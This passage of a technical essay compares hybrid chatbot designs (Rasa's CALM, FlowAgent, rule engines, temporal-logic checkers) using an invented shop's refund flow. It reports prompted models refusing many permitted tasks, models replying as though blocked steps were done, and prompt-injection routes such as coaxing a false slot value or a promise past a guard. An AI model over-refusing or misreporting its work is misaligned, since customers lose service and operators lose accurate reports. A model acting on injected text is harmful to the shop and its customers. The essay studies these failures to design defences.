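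The chatbot held about 1,000 conversations a day and ended the development period with an average user rating of 3.55 out of 5, against 3.47 across all the teams in Amazon's competition. It then finished second of nine in the final, with 3.58. Conversations averaged 3.64 when the scripted food component took the second turn and 3.49 when the neural model did. But users' answers helped determine which component took over, so the difference may come from the users.

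Chi and colleagues report no ratings for a version that kept the model's questions, so the evidence for deleting those questions is the team's own observation that they were disorienting. Holding a pleasant chat is also easier than processing a refund correctly.

### CALM: a model that writes commands

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM, Rasa's framework. In CALM, the model reads every message along with the transcript, the available flows and the slots still to fill. It then writes one or more commands in a small language, and ordinary code validates and carries them out. The original language had seven commands: start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, make small talk, answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a person, and ask the user to clarify.

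In the current syntax, the shop's conversation might produce these commands:

| Customer's message | Commands from the model | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to return my boots. It's order 482137." | `start flow return_item`<br>`set slot order_number 482137` | Emails a code and asks for it |
| "Do you have a shop in Leeds?" | `search and reply` | Answers from the shop's documents, then asks for the code again |
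| "Sorry, the order number is 482173." | `set slot order_number 482173` | Replaces the number and, if the designers planned for this, emails a new code |
| "550917" | `set slot code 550917` | Checks the code |

CALM returns to the flow using a stack, a list in which the newest item is always on top. The question about Leeds puts a short search routine on top of the returns flow. Once that routine has answered, the software removes it, leaving the returns flow on top and still waiting for the code. The return therefore resumes even if the model's answer about Leeds never mentions it.

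Rasa calls such routines repair patterns and provides them for interruptions, corrections, cancellations and several other cases, so designers write only the normal course of each task. According to Rasa's current documentation, small talk is off by default, and an off-topic remark gets a stock reply unless the operator lets a model answer freely.

The correction needs more care than the digression. In one of the test conversations by Bocklisch and colleagues, a user who is about to confirm a $100 transfer changes it to $110, and the assistant asks for confirmation again. The shop's flow must likewise discard the old code when the order number changes, or the identity check will carry over to the new order, as in the earlier jacket example. Flows can clear stored values, as the paper's example does with the amount and the result of the funds check when the user's balance is too low. Operators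 can also require the user to confirm a correction before the software stores it.

### How CALM compared with an intent-based assistant

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and once with Rasa's older intent-based method. They ran both through 71 scripted conversations of 2 to 19 turns, using GPT-4 as CALM's model. CALM passed 95.8 percent of the conversations, and the older method passed 47.9 percent.

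| Kind of conversation | Tests | Passed by CALM | Passed by intent-based assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows the expected path | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| User corrects something | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| User digresses | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| User cancels | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Request is ambiguous | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 15 | 13 | 8 |

CALM and the older method performed almost equally when conversations followed the expected path, so nearly all of CALM's advantage came from conversations that left it. Shi and colleagues complained that scripts need separate connections for every digression, and that complaint seems to apply to the older method here.

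The comparison favours CALM in some ways. The authors worked for Rasa, and they built both assistants using the 71 conversations as a guide, so neither faced unfamiliar tests. The zero for corrections reflects what the team built with similar effort, and an intent-based assistant could still be capable of handling them. More importantly for misrouting, each test was a different path through a conversation. The authors say they did not test how well either assistant handles different wordings of the same request, which is where a router usually goes wrong.

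### When a valid command is the wrong one

According to Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding*, a command can use only flows and knowledge bases that already exist. That prevents the assistant from inventing a refund procedure, but the command may still not match what the user meant.

Suppose the shop's customer has two recent orders and, while returning her boots, asks, "Has 482173 shipped yet?" The model should look for an answer. If it writes `set slot order_number 482173` instead, the flow accepts the command because it is valid and the order exists. The flow then emails a new code to the address on that order, which is also hers, and she types it in. Every check passes, and the shop refunds the wrong item.

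Rasa's manual *Dialogue Understanding Tests* includes a milder example. A user adding a contact gives the handle "@barts", and the model puts it in the slot for the contact's name. The tool described in the manual compares the model's commands with the expected ones. This is a sensible response to the problem because it exposes errors that a validity check would miss.

Rasa's instructions to the model also affect which errors are likely. Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* reproduces the prompts for several OpenAI models, which instruct the model to favor starting a flow when it is unclear whether to do that or search for an answer. This has the same effect as setting a low confidence threshold for every flow, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. The prompt for GPT-5.2 instructs the model to extract values without validating them, because the system will do that later. If the flow's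 designers assume the model has already filtered out bad values, neither the model nor the flow checks them. A similar gap may have existed between Meta's assistant and its account recovery system.

These instructions can change without any edit to a flow. Rasa's migration guide warns that version 3.16 changed the default models and prompts, so operators should rerun the command tests after upgrading.

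Bocklisch and colleagues claim that the design completely prevents a malicious user from overriding the business logic through prompt injection, because the model's commands cannot edit or remove flows on the stack. This overstates the design's safety, because an attacker may not need to change the logic if they can get the model to put a false value in a slot that the logic trusts. The result of an identity check should therefore never be in a slot that the model can fill. Salesforce gives the same rule for Agent Script.

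### FlowAgent: checks before and after the model's choice

FlowAgent, the design by Shi and colleagues, leaves the model in charge of the conversation but checks each step it chooses. Designers describe a workflow in a mixture of prose and code. They list the available actions and replies, and state which steps must come before each one. Part of the shop's workflow might look like this:

```
APIs:
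  - name: find_order
    pre: []
  - name: send_code
    pre: ['find_order']
  - name: check_code
    pre: ['send_code']
  - name: issue_refund
    pre: ['check_code']
ANSWERs:
  - name: answer_out_of_workflow_questions
  - name: request_information
```

A longer passage of prose and simplified code then describes the normal order of steps. Before the model chooses a step, the software lists those that are currently unavailable. The model may still choose one of these, so the software also checks its choice and rejects any step whose requirements are missing. The model receives the reason for the rejection and can try again within the same turn.

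This design handles the question about Leeds easily, because answering an outside question doesn't require any earlier step. For the correction, the model can call `find_order` again with the new number, as FlowAgent does in the paper when a patient switches hospitals. But the model may not send a new code, because `check_code` requires `send_code`, which has already run for the old order. Unless the software also records which order each step covered, it will let the model skip the second email.

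The team tested FlowAgent on three collections of workflows, two built from the public dialogue datasets STAR and SGD and one drawn from Tencent's own business. One language model played the user and another judged whether the user had achieved their main goals. The baselines used ReAct, a common method in which a model reads the workflow as text and alternates between reasoning and acting. The team wrote that text as prose, as code and as a flowchart. In the off-script tests, users changed their requests, skipped steps or answered a question with something irrelevant.

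| Successful conversations with GPT-4o | Best baseline | FlowAgent | Best baseline, off-script | FlowAgent, off-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company workflows | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent was slightly better on two collections and slightly worse on the third when users were cooperative. Its advantage was larger with off-script users, where it nearly doubled the best baseline's success rate. But Shi and colleagues describe FlowAgent's decline in those tests as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in its success rate from 67.7 to 32.0 percent. Task progress, the share of sub-tasks completed, fell much less, from 85.1 to 75.2 percent. Off-script users therefore got most of what they needed but often not all of it, which is little help if the missing step is, for example, the refund for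 a return.

FlowAgent did much better on single replies than on whole conversations. With another model, Qwen2-72B, it gave an acceptable reply to 71.7 percent of off-script messages on the company workflows, but only 30.2 percent of the off-script conversations succeeded. An operator who tests replies one at a time could easily overestimate such an assistant.

The team also removed the checks to see which ones mattered. On the company workflows, success with off-script users was 57.3 percent with both kinds, 55.7 percent without the later check and 43.8 percent with neither. On SGD, removing the later check alone cut success from 16.7 to 8.3 percent. The full system scored higher here than in the main off-script test, so only comparisons within this experiment are safe. These suggest that advice beforehand accounted for most of the improvement on the company workflows, and blocking by the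 later check accounted for most of it on SGD.

All the simulated users were merely disorganised. *PolicyGuide* points out that nobody evaluated FlowAgent as a safeguard against policy violations, so these results do not show whether it would resist a customer who bargains for a refund.

### Interruptions with newer models

GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B are now old, and a stronger model might keep its place in a workflow without a stack or a controller. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 configurations of voice models from OpenAI, Google and others. Each followed a written workflow, such as processing an insurance claim, while a simulated user interrupted mid-sentence. A judging model checked 428 replies per configuration against criteria written for each interruption. It agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

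The share of replies that met every criterion ranged from 40 to 70 percent. Models handled unrelated requests like the one about Leeds fairly well, passing 65 to 90 percent of the time. They were worst at ignoring an "mm-hm", after which OpenAI's models carried on correctly only 7 to 31 percent of the time. That test is strict, since the model had to resume its sentence exactly where it stopped, and failing it may only annoy the user.

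A sample failure on a correction is more serious. The user fixes a misspelt email address, and the model accepts the new address but doesn't go on to send a summary there, which was the next step. In the shop example, the assistant would thank the customer for the corrected order number and never mention the return again. *STAGE* (2026) makes the same point about business processes in general, that a model can judge the immediate question correctly and still fail to complete the process that depends on it.

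For 24 of the 26 configurations that Tang and colleagues compared with a baseline model, performance on the next task fell as the conversation went on. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 and one configuration of its GPT Realtime 2. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a related weakness in six strong models that carried out tasks on websites. When users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, the models often continued with outdated assumptions.

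### How much control should the script have?

The most informative experiment varies only how the script's record reaches the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) simulated a user who steers a purchasing project over 44 messages, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one and mentioning finished steps again. An assistant succeeded only if it carried out every due step exactly once and took no other steps. The simplest version of the assistant received only the transcript. Others received an accurate checklist, or an instruction for each message such as "already done". The strictest version combined the instructions with code that blocked invalid steps, roughly as FlowAgent does.

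On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without extra reasoning succeeded 38 percent of the time with the transcript, 55 percent with the checklist, 84 percent with instructions and 98 percent with blocking. Displaying the right information was not enough. In one example, the checklist marked a step as done, and the model mentioned this in its reply but then repeated the step.

Those figures depend on a component that matches each message to a step. This component matched the standard wording almost perfectly, so the team had another model rewrite every request and repeated the test on 64 projects.

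| What the model receives | Success, standard wording | Success, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 41% | 50% |
| Accurate checklist | 62% | 61% |
| An instruction for each message | 92% | 58% |
| Instructions, with invalid steps blocked | 100% | 78% |

The matcher's accuracy fell only to about 97.6 percent, but over 44 messages that is roughly one error per project. If it wrongly matched a request to a finished step, the model received the instruction "already done", followed it, and didn't carry out the request. Results for the two versions without a matcher changed no more than chance would explain. Blocking still gave the best result, but much of its advantage had depended on the user's wording.

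Blocking a step can also mislead the user. With a smaller model, 70 of 86 blocked steps led to replies that read as though the work had been done. When the software reported the refusal to the model in the same turn, as FlowAgent does, none of 89 blocked steps led to such a reply.

Better models reduce the need for all this. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all 32 projects from the transcript alone when the brief said that each step should happen only once. When the brief left that out, it failed in half of the projects. Even with 32 successes out of 32, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 9 percent, which is too high for refunds.

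Strict control did harm when the script's record was not enough to determine whether something was due. On PM-Bench, which tests whether a model recognises from ordinary text that something has become due, Zhang and colleagues blocked every choice that the matcher classified as not due. The smaller model then scored 55 percent, compared with 63 percent when it had only the transcript. Of the roughly 22 choices blocked in each run, 17 were correct.

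### Does an interpreter remove misrouting?

Using the model as the interpreter instead of the fallback removes some errors. An intent classifier usually processes each message by itself, so no confidence threshold would help it interpret "550917", or the reply "sadly" from a traveller asked about flying economy, an example from Bocklisch and colleagues. CALM's model receives the pending question along with the message, so it can fill the slot. It might also have recognised that the Tessa user who wrote "hurting myself" was answering the lesson's question, although a cautious designer would still want someone to check.

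The remaining errors occur when a message is turned into a command, and they are harder to notice. A message that a classifier can't place with confidence at least goes to a fallback log, as the smartwatch messages did, but an interpreter that misreads a message produces an ordinary command, and the flow runs normally. Zhang and colleagues' blocking code had this weakness too. When a request named two steps that were both due, the code allowed whichever one the model selected, because it could check only whether a step was permitted.

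Voice assistants add another step where errors can occur. Rasa's software can now ignore an "mm-hm" while the assistant is talking, which should prevent many of the failures in *IHBench*. It uses a small classifier to separate short acknowledgements from short answers. If the classifier labels a real "yes" as an acknowledgement, the message never reaches the interpreter.

None of these studies compares the two arrangements directly, so it is still unclear how much misrouting falls overall. CALM was compared with an intent-based assistant, not one that falls back on a language model, and Zhang and colleagues varied the controls around a model that always directed the conversation. A fair test would run the same real messages through both arrangements and have people label the outcomes, including for messages the router accepted with high confidence.

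Until then, an operator can limit the damage by having the flow show how it has interpreted a request before it does anything irreversible. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software show which step it has matched to a request, and ask when it finds no match. For the customer with two orders, "Refund the blue jacket from order 482173?" would expose the mistake. The item's name matters more than the order number, because she typed that number herself and might well approve it without checking it.

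## What can be guaranteed about the whole system

Stanford's, Rasa's and Tencent's designs all leave some chance that the assistant will misread a customer. The invented shop may still want to guarantee that nobody gets a refund without verified identity, that every report of a dangerous product reaches its safety team, and that the assistant never makes a false promise. The shop can prove the refund guarantee under certain assumptions. The guarantee about safety reports is at most as reliable as the shop's router, and the shop can only test for false promises.

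In October 2026, Handschuh and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen published a catalogue of thirteen hybrid patterns. It includes a method for working out which claims a hybrid system can support, and experiments on several of the patterns.

### A model's answer as evidence

The catalogue grew out of FrameX, a rule engine, which is a program that stores facts and derives new ones using if-then rules. In many assistants the model runs the conversation and calls other software, but in FrameX a rule issues a request to the model when the rule's conditions hold. A separate program sends the request and records the reply as data. Other rules then determine whether anything in the reply counts as a fact.

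For example, one program reads a contract between Beta GmbH, the provider, and Acme AG, the customer. The model must support each statement with a word-for-word quote. If it reports that the customer is Acme AG and quotes "Acme AG (the Customer)", the software searches the contract for those words. A rule accepts the statement because the quote is in the contract and a contract is the right kind of document to establish who the customer is. If the quote were missing, another rule would reject the statement and record why.

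This check can't catch every misreading. If the model named Beta GmbH as the customer and quoted the whole opening sentence, the false statement would pass because the quote is genuine. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible wrong value can pass, and recommend a second reader or a cross-check.

They set out five invariants, conditions that every combination of model and rules should satisfy:

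1. The engine never runs rules or code from the model unchecked.
2. The system records each answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that someone can replay and audit the run.
3. Rules determine which statements count, which step comes next and when the task is complete.
4. Rules accept a statement because of evidence they can check. They ignore the model's stated confidence.
5. The system keeps a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact separate.

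Ignoring the last condition can be expensive. If the shop's fraud check times out and the software records "no fraud found", the flow will pay the refund without a completed fraud check.

The catalogue also names five failure patterns, most of them seen in projects from a 2026 hackathon:

| Failure pattern | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silent rule override | Code changes the model's verdict before the rules read it | Make the correction in a rule, where it leaves a record |
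| Circular evaluation | The test cases or correct answers come from the model, prompt or developer under test | Fix the cases and answers before the first run |
| Self-judge | A model grades its own answers | Use a rule or a different model |
| Prose policy | The policy exists only as sentences in a prompt | Write it as rules that software can test |
| Decorative check | The system runs a check, but nothing depends on the result | Make a rule act on the result |

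One system built for comparison in the hackathon had an override that silently recorded "yes" whenever the system could not reach the judging model, so the rules worked correctly on a verdict that no model had given.

### Cases the rules leave open

Rules seldom cover every case, so the catalogue's "division by competence" pattern sends a model only the cases that the rules leave undecided. In its example, a university's rules have already decided two of three admission files. The model assesses the third, and an admissions officer decides it after receiving the file with the model's assessment attached as a note.

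The catalogue warns against using the model's own confidence to select these cases. They should be the ones where the rules returned "unknown" or conflicting results. This avoids the calibration problem with confidence thresholds, but it doesn't help when a rule gives a definite answer based on a misread fact. Handschuh and colleagues have not yet measured how well this pattern works.

In the "fail-safe union" pattern, the model can only make a decision stricter. The designers rank the possible outcomes by strictness, for example release, hold and block. The rules and the model each give a verdict on a payment, and the strictest one applies. A failed or unreadable reply from the model counts as "hold", so it can't cause a payment to be released.

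A hackathon team tested a language model combined with code checks on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300 and the code checks alone paid 89, while the combination paid none. The combination wrongly held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On an earlier test, which the team ran blind before adding further checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices, the model 337 and the code 174. If the errors of the model and the code had been unrelated, about 98 bad invoices would have passed both (600 × 337/600 × 174/600). Far fewer did because the model and the code tended to miss different invoices.

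Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the test. They also advise against using the pattern where the stricter outcome does harm, such as withholding an emergency call.

### Long intake protocols

The catalogue's strongest result concerns intake interviews, in which an assistant works through a set of questions and reaches a decision. Handschuh and colleagues generated protocols of 4 to 96 questions and compared two versions of the assistant. In the hybrid version, rules selected each question, one model worded it, another judged whether the reply answered it, and rules then chose the next step. In the other version, a model received all the rules and applied them itself during the conversation.

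The hybrid reached the right decision in all 770 runs. The model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

The model must have become less reliable on each question as the protocol grew, because a small, constant error rate does not explain the decline. A model that handled each question correctly 99.3 percent of the time would get about half of the 96-question interviews right, but it would also fail more than a quarter of the 48-question ones. The tested model did far better than that on the 48-question interviews.

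The hybrid had an advantage because it ran the same kind of rules that determined the right answer. It could fail only by misjudging a reply, and synthetic replies may be easier to judge than a frightened or rambling patient's. The result is still good evidence that a long procedure should be written in code. It also held for weaker models. With reasoning switched off, the same model on its own was right in 10 of 30 conversations, and as part of the hybrid it was right in all 30.

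The catalogue reports cases where the hybrid did not help. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right all 12 times at well under half the hybrid's cost. A small model that was poor at copying quotes extracted 45 percent of values correctly in the hybrid, down from 60 percent, because the rules rejected correct values that came with inexact quotes.

### The fault in the triage hybrid

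In a telephone-triage experiment with 14 simulated callers, the model alone initially did better than the hybrid, assigning the right level of urgency in 274 of 280 runs, compared with 243 for the hybrid.

Handschuh and colleagues traced the hybrid's errors to a single cause in the judge, the model that decides whether a caller has answered the question. They found it by reading the recorded verdicts and the reasons for them, and they corrected it in one place. They don't describe the fault, but their advice elsewhere suggests a possibility. They warn designers not to use "yes" and "no" as verdicts, because a judge can confuse them with the content of a reply. For example, if a caller says no when asked about chest pain, the judge should record that the caller has answered. If it writes "no", meaning no pain, the flow treats the question as unanswered. The labels "answered" and "not answered"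 prevent this confusion.

After the repair, the hybrid was right in 278 of the 280 runs. This is weak evidence that the repair worked in general, because the team had used those callers to find the fault. The hybrid was also right in 199 of 200 runs with new callers, which is much better evidence.

The repaired hybrid was about as accurate as the model alone, so accuracy is no reason to choose it here. Its advantages were a lower cost per call and a record that let the team find the fault. A single model's final answer alone would have given them much less evidence.

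*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) also has a model carry out written guidelines instead of making the triage decision itself. The model picks one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and answers its questions from a short intake note. The system sent at most 2 percent of cases to more urgent care than they needed, while models that answered directly did so in up to 50 percent of the same cases.

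### No refund without verified identity

Even 770 correct runs in a row do not prove that the next will be correct. The shop can get a stronger guarantee for refunds, because a guard can make the outcome independent of what the model does.

Take the guard from the Agent Script example, which permits a refund only if the current order is the one that the last matching code covered. The proof goes step by step through a conversation:

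- At the start, no code has matched, so the record of the covered order is empty.
- Only the function that checks codes can change that record, and it does so only after a match with the code it sent to the address on that order.
- Every other step, including anything the model writes, leaves the record alone.
- Therefore, if the covered order equals the current one, a matching code was entered for it. Since every refund passes the guard, no refund happens without one.

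The argument does not rely on the model's behaviour, so it holds for a weak model, a new model or one that a customer has completely fooled. It does rely on the guard's inputs, and the shop has to control who can write each of them:

| Value | Who may write it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Current order number | Customer, flow or model | A false number cannot match an order that no code covered |
| Order the code covered | Code-checking function only | Anyone who can write it can skip the check |
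| Email address for the code | Shop's order records only | A customer who supplies the address can receive the code |
| Price | Shop's order records only | A false price could bring an expensive item under the $100 limit |

Meta's system lacked an effective control of this kind on the email address.

The proof also fails if any route to the money bypasses the guard. If the model can issue store credit without a check, the proof covers only card refunds. The order number must also stay the same between the guard's check and the payment. The shop must limit guesses at the six-digit code, because a program with unlimited attempts could try all one million possibilities.

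The shop has proved only that someone entered the right code. A thief with access to the customer's mailbox could do that too, so the shop should not describe the guarantee as proof of who the customer is.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for such a rule: prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. An instruction to verify customers is prompt-only, and the shop's guard is code-checked. To make the rule capability-bound, the shop could give the model no access to the payment system, so only the flow could request a refund.

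A guard also has to read the actual state of the system, since the conversation may not contain it. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tested whether models would reject unsafe commands to industrial machines. When the researchers added the permitted ranges to the input, a small Mistral model rejected 32 of 35 out-of-range commands instead of 8. But the paper notes that if a command's safety depends on what the machine is doing, judging it requires the machine's state.

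### Enforcing the order of steps

Writing every guard by hand becomes difficult when a policy has many rules about the order of actions, so researchers have built general checkers for such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, in which developers write the rules in a small formal language. Whenever the model proposes an action, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the conversation history would break a rule. If it would, the model must propose something else.

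In tests simulating a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The models also completed slightly more tasks, though Claude still completed only about three-quarters of them. Developers have to supply correct rules and functions that look up facts such as who placed an order. With commercial models, a rejected action requires sending the whole prompt again, which takes time and costs money.

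The 100 percent figure means that the software followed the rules as written. One rule requires the model to look up a user by email before it opens an order, and requires the order to belong to that user. Someone who knows only the customer's email address would pass. Another rule is meant to limit refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula published by Kamath and colleagues accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it would allow a refund to someone else's card unless the refund tool checks the owner. The solver cannot detect either weakness because it has only the formula for each rule.

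*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (*G*) and "eventually" (*F*) to ordinary logic. Its software, ContrAgent, converts each rule into a small program that tracks the conversation one action at a time.

This approach makes clear which rules software can enforce immediately. "Never refund more than $42" is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. The software can block a $50 refund before it happens. A rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation has the form

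*G*(refund → *F* confirmation).

A rule that requires the model to send a confirmation at some point cannot be broken until the conversation ends, because the model might still send it. ContrAgent can only remind the model at the end and record a failure if the model still does not send the confirmation. Vivint's survey rule was of this kind, which is why it needed a trigger. Designers can also require the confirmation to be the model's next action. ContrAgent then rejects any other action, but the conversation may still end before the model sends the confirmation.

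Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedure allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
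| Second model checks each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

ContrAgent improved on a prompt mostly by helping more legitimate customers. A model with the procedure in its prompt blocked nearly as many forbidden tasks, but it also refused many allowed ones, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the prompted model completed only 18 percent of allowed tasks. Newer models may refuse less often. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent is derived from the company's software, so an independent test would be useful.

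### Guarantees that depend on another part

Each part of a hybrid system may depend on another part working correctly. An assume–guarantee contract expresses this dependence as a pair (*A*, *G*), meaning that the component guarantees *G* if the assumption *A* holds.

Suppose the shop's payment service assumes that every request is for a verified order, a condition we can call *v*. In return it guarantees *p*, that the money goes only to the original card. The returns flow assumes nothing and guarantees *v*, because it has the guard. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the standard formula for combining two contracts:

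guarantee = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂
assumption = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

Here ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The payment service guarantees *p* only when *v* holds, so its full guarantee is *p* ∪ ¬*v*. Combining the service with the flow gives the guarantee *v* ∩ *p* and the assumption *v* ∪ ¬(*v* ∩ *p*), which is always true. The shop can therefore promise, without conditions, that every refund is for a verified order and goes to the original card.

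If the language model can also send requests to the payment service, the same formula leaves *v* as an assumption of the whole system, because the model guarantees nothing. Every component may still meet its own contract, but nothing then ensures that orders are verified. A related operation, the quotient, calculates what a missing component would have to guarantee. Here that is *v*, so the shop needs a guard between the model and the payment service.

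The calculation is easy, but it works only if someone has written down the payment service's assumption. Meta's developers might have caught their error this way if someone had written down the account-recovery system's assumption that the address was already registered to the account.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) adds that the contract for the whole system should leave out conditions that only connect its parts. For example, customers need a guarantee about refunds, not about the value of an internal variable.

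### Every emergency reaches the emergency flow

Suppose the shop also sells heaters, and a customer writes, "I'm sending this back, it started smoking while my son was asleep." The message should go to a safety flow that tells her to unplug the heater and alerts an employee. The shop can prove that the flow does these things once it starts. But if the router recognises only 90 percent of such messages, the flow can help at most 90 percent of the customers who send them.

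This limit is the router's recall, and it can be low even in medical systems. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) trained a model to sort calls about eye problems. Its recall for emergencies rose from 9.5 to 69.0 percent, but it still missed 13 of the 42 emergencies in the test. With so few emergencies, the true recall could plausibly be from about 54 to 81 percent.

The shop could start the safety flow if either the router or a separate list of danger words flags a message. This is a fail-safe union, and its recall can't be lower than that of the better detector. Suppose the router catches 90 percent of dangerous messages and the list catches 80 percent. Together they catch 98 percent if their misses are unrelated, but only 90 percent if the list catches nothing that the router misses. The combination can also produce more false alarms than either detector alone, though an unnecessary warning about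 a heater does the shop little harm.

A better solution is to remove the router from the decision. The returns flow could ask everyone who returns an electrical item, "Did it smoke, spark or get unusually hot?" with yes and no buttons. The shop could then prove that every customer who completes such a return has answered the question. It could not prove that they answered truthfully, or that a customer who never reached the returns flow got the same warning. If customers type their answers instead of pressing a button, the shop also relies on a model to interpret them.

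### No false promise

A false promise is harder to rule out because it can take countless forms and, like the British shop's invented coupon, may involve no action that a guard could block. When Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against instructions hidden in emails and other documents, 82 percent of the attacks it missed involved no harmful action. Some succeeded through the text of the reply alone.

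FlowAgent, the design by Shi and colleagues, partly guards against false promises. If a patient demands the result of a booking that has not happened, the software blocks the reply type "inform appointment result" until the booking step has run. But the model chooses the reply type, so it can avoid this block by announcing a successful booking in a reply labelled as an answer to a question outside the workflow, a type that has no requirements.

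Designers can narrow the problem by letting the model write less. In another of the catalogue's patterns, the model writes the words before and after an amount without seeing it. Code inserts the amount and rejects the sentence if the model has added any digits. This prevents a wrong fee, but not a promise made without figures. Checks for particular words can also mislead. Handschuh and colleagues note that a search for "admitted" also matches a reply that says "not admitted".

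The shop therefore has to test whatever free text remains. Suppose a share *p* of conversations contains a false promise. The chance of finding none in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1 percent, or up to 100 false promises a month for a shop with 100,000 monthly conversations. To lower that limit to one a month, the shop would need 300,000 clean tests.

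Reviewers must also recognise any false promises that appear in the tests. If they notice only 90 percent, the limit rises to 3/(0.9*n*).

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated runs often are not. The triage experiment had 280 runs but only 14 callers, so even if every run had succeeded, the system could still fail for about 19 percent of all callers.

The tests must also resemble future use. The invoice system paid none of 300 bad invoices, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on its error rate. In the earlier blind test, before the team added more checks, the rate was 4.8 percent. The new checks may well have worked, but the limit applies to other invoices only if the 300 were a fair sample of them, and fraudsters would look for invoices that get through.

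Customers who bargain with a chatbot may find failures that random testing misses. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets the model to promise a refund. A test of 3,000 random wordings has about a 74 percent chance of finding none. But a persistent customer changes each message in response to the last refusal, and may find one much sooner than random testing would. If she posts it online, everyone who copies it may get the promise. The failure rate then depends on how many people read her post, so a test that found no failures can't put an upper limit on it.

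The shop can hire people to attack the assistant in the same way. It can fix any weakness they find and test for it again after later changes, but it can't derive a percentage from their failed attempts.

### Retesting after a change

A guarantee applies to the version of the system that the shop proved or tested. What it needs to check again depends on what changed:

| Change | What the shop can reuse | What it needs to check |
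|---|---|---|
| Refund rules or flow | Recorded model answers | Fixed test cases and the proof for the guard |
| Model or prompt | The proof, if the guard and write permissions are the same | Routing, emergency recall and promises, in new conversations |
| A new tool or route to the model | Tests of parts that the route does not affect | Whether every payment still passes a guard |
| Payment service or other outside system | Proofs that do not depend on it | Every proof that does |

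FrameX stores each model answer and reuses it when the same request comes up, so a developer can easily test a rule change by rerunning old cases without calling the model. Any difference in the result must then come from the rules. If a new rule sends the model a different request, there is no stored answer, and the developer has to call the model again.

Replay cannot test a new model because it would supply the old model's answers, so the test would pass even if the new model got everything wrong.

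When a model drafts a new rule, the catalogue's software runs the fixed test cases before and after the change and lists any that newly fail. In one trial, a model revised a decision table for the European rules on compensating airline passengers, correcting all six failing cases without breaking any others. These tests miss errors in situations that no case covers. Checking the rules themselves can find some of those errors, such as an unreachable rule (one that can never apply). The catalogue's checks found every structural fault of this kind that the team had planted. When models reviewed equivalent code or prompts with 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts.

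Changing the model can make a system much less safe if its safety depends on the prompt. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller version, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompt blocked fell from 94 to 45 percent, while the share that ContrAgent blocked stayed at 98 percent. The shop would still need to test whether the new model helps customers as well as the old one did.

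A comparison of the two models should use the same conversations for both, since similar averages can hide new errors. In the eye-care study, the trained model caught 26 emergencies that the original had missed, but missed one that the original had caught. The recall figures alone do not show that new miss, which could be the most serious case in the set.

The fixed conversations should include handoffs from the script to the model and back, with questions asked in the middle of a return, corrected order numbers and codes typed late. They should also include messages that the script has always rejected. Cass's upgrade to Tessa could have passed a test of every scripted lesson, because the new answers probably appeared only when a user asked something outside the lessons.

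Changes to outside systems are easier to overlook because the shop's own code stays the same. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes recording which conditions each proof relies on. If a payment provider changes its access policy, developers can then find every guarantee that depends on it. For the shop, that would include the guarantee that no refund can bypass the guard.
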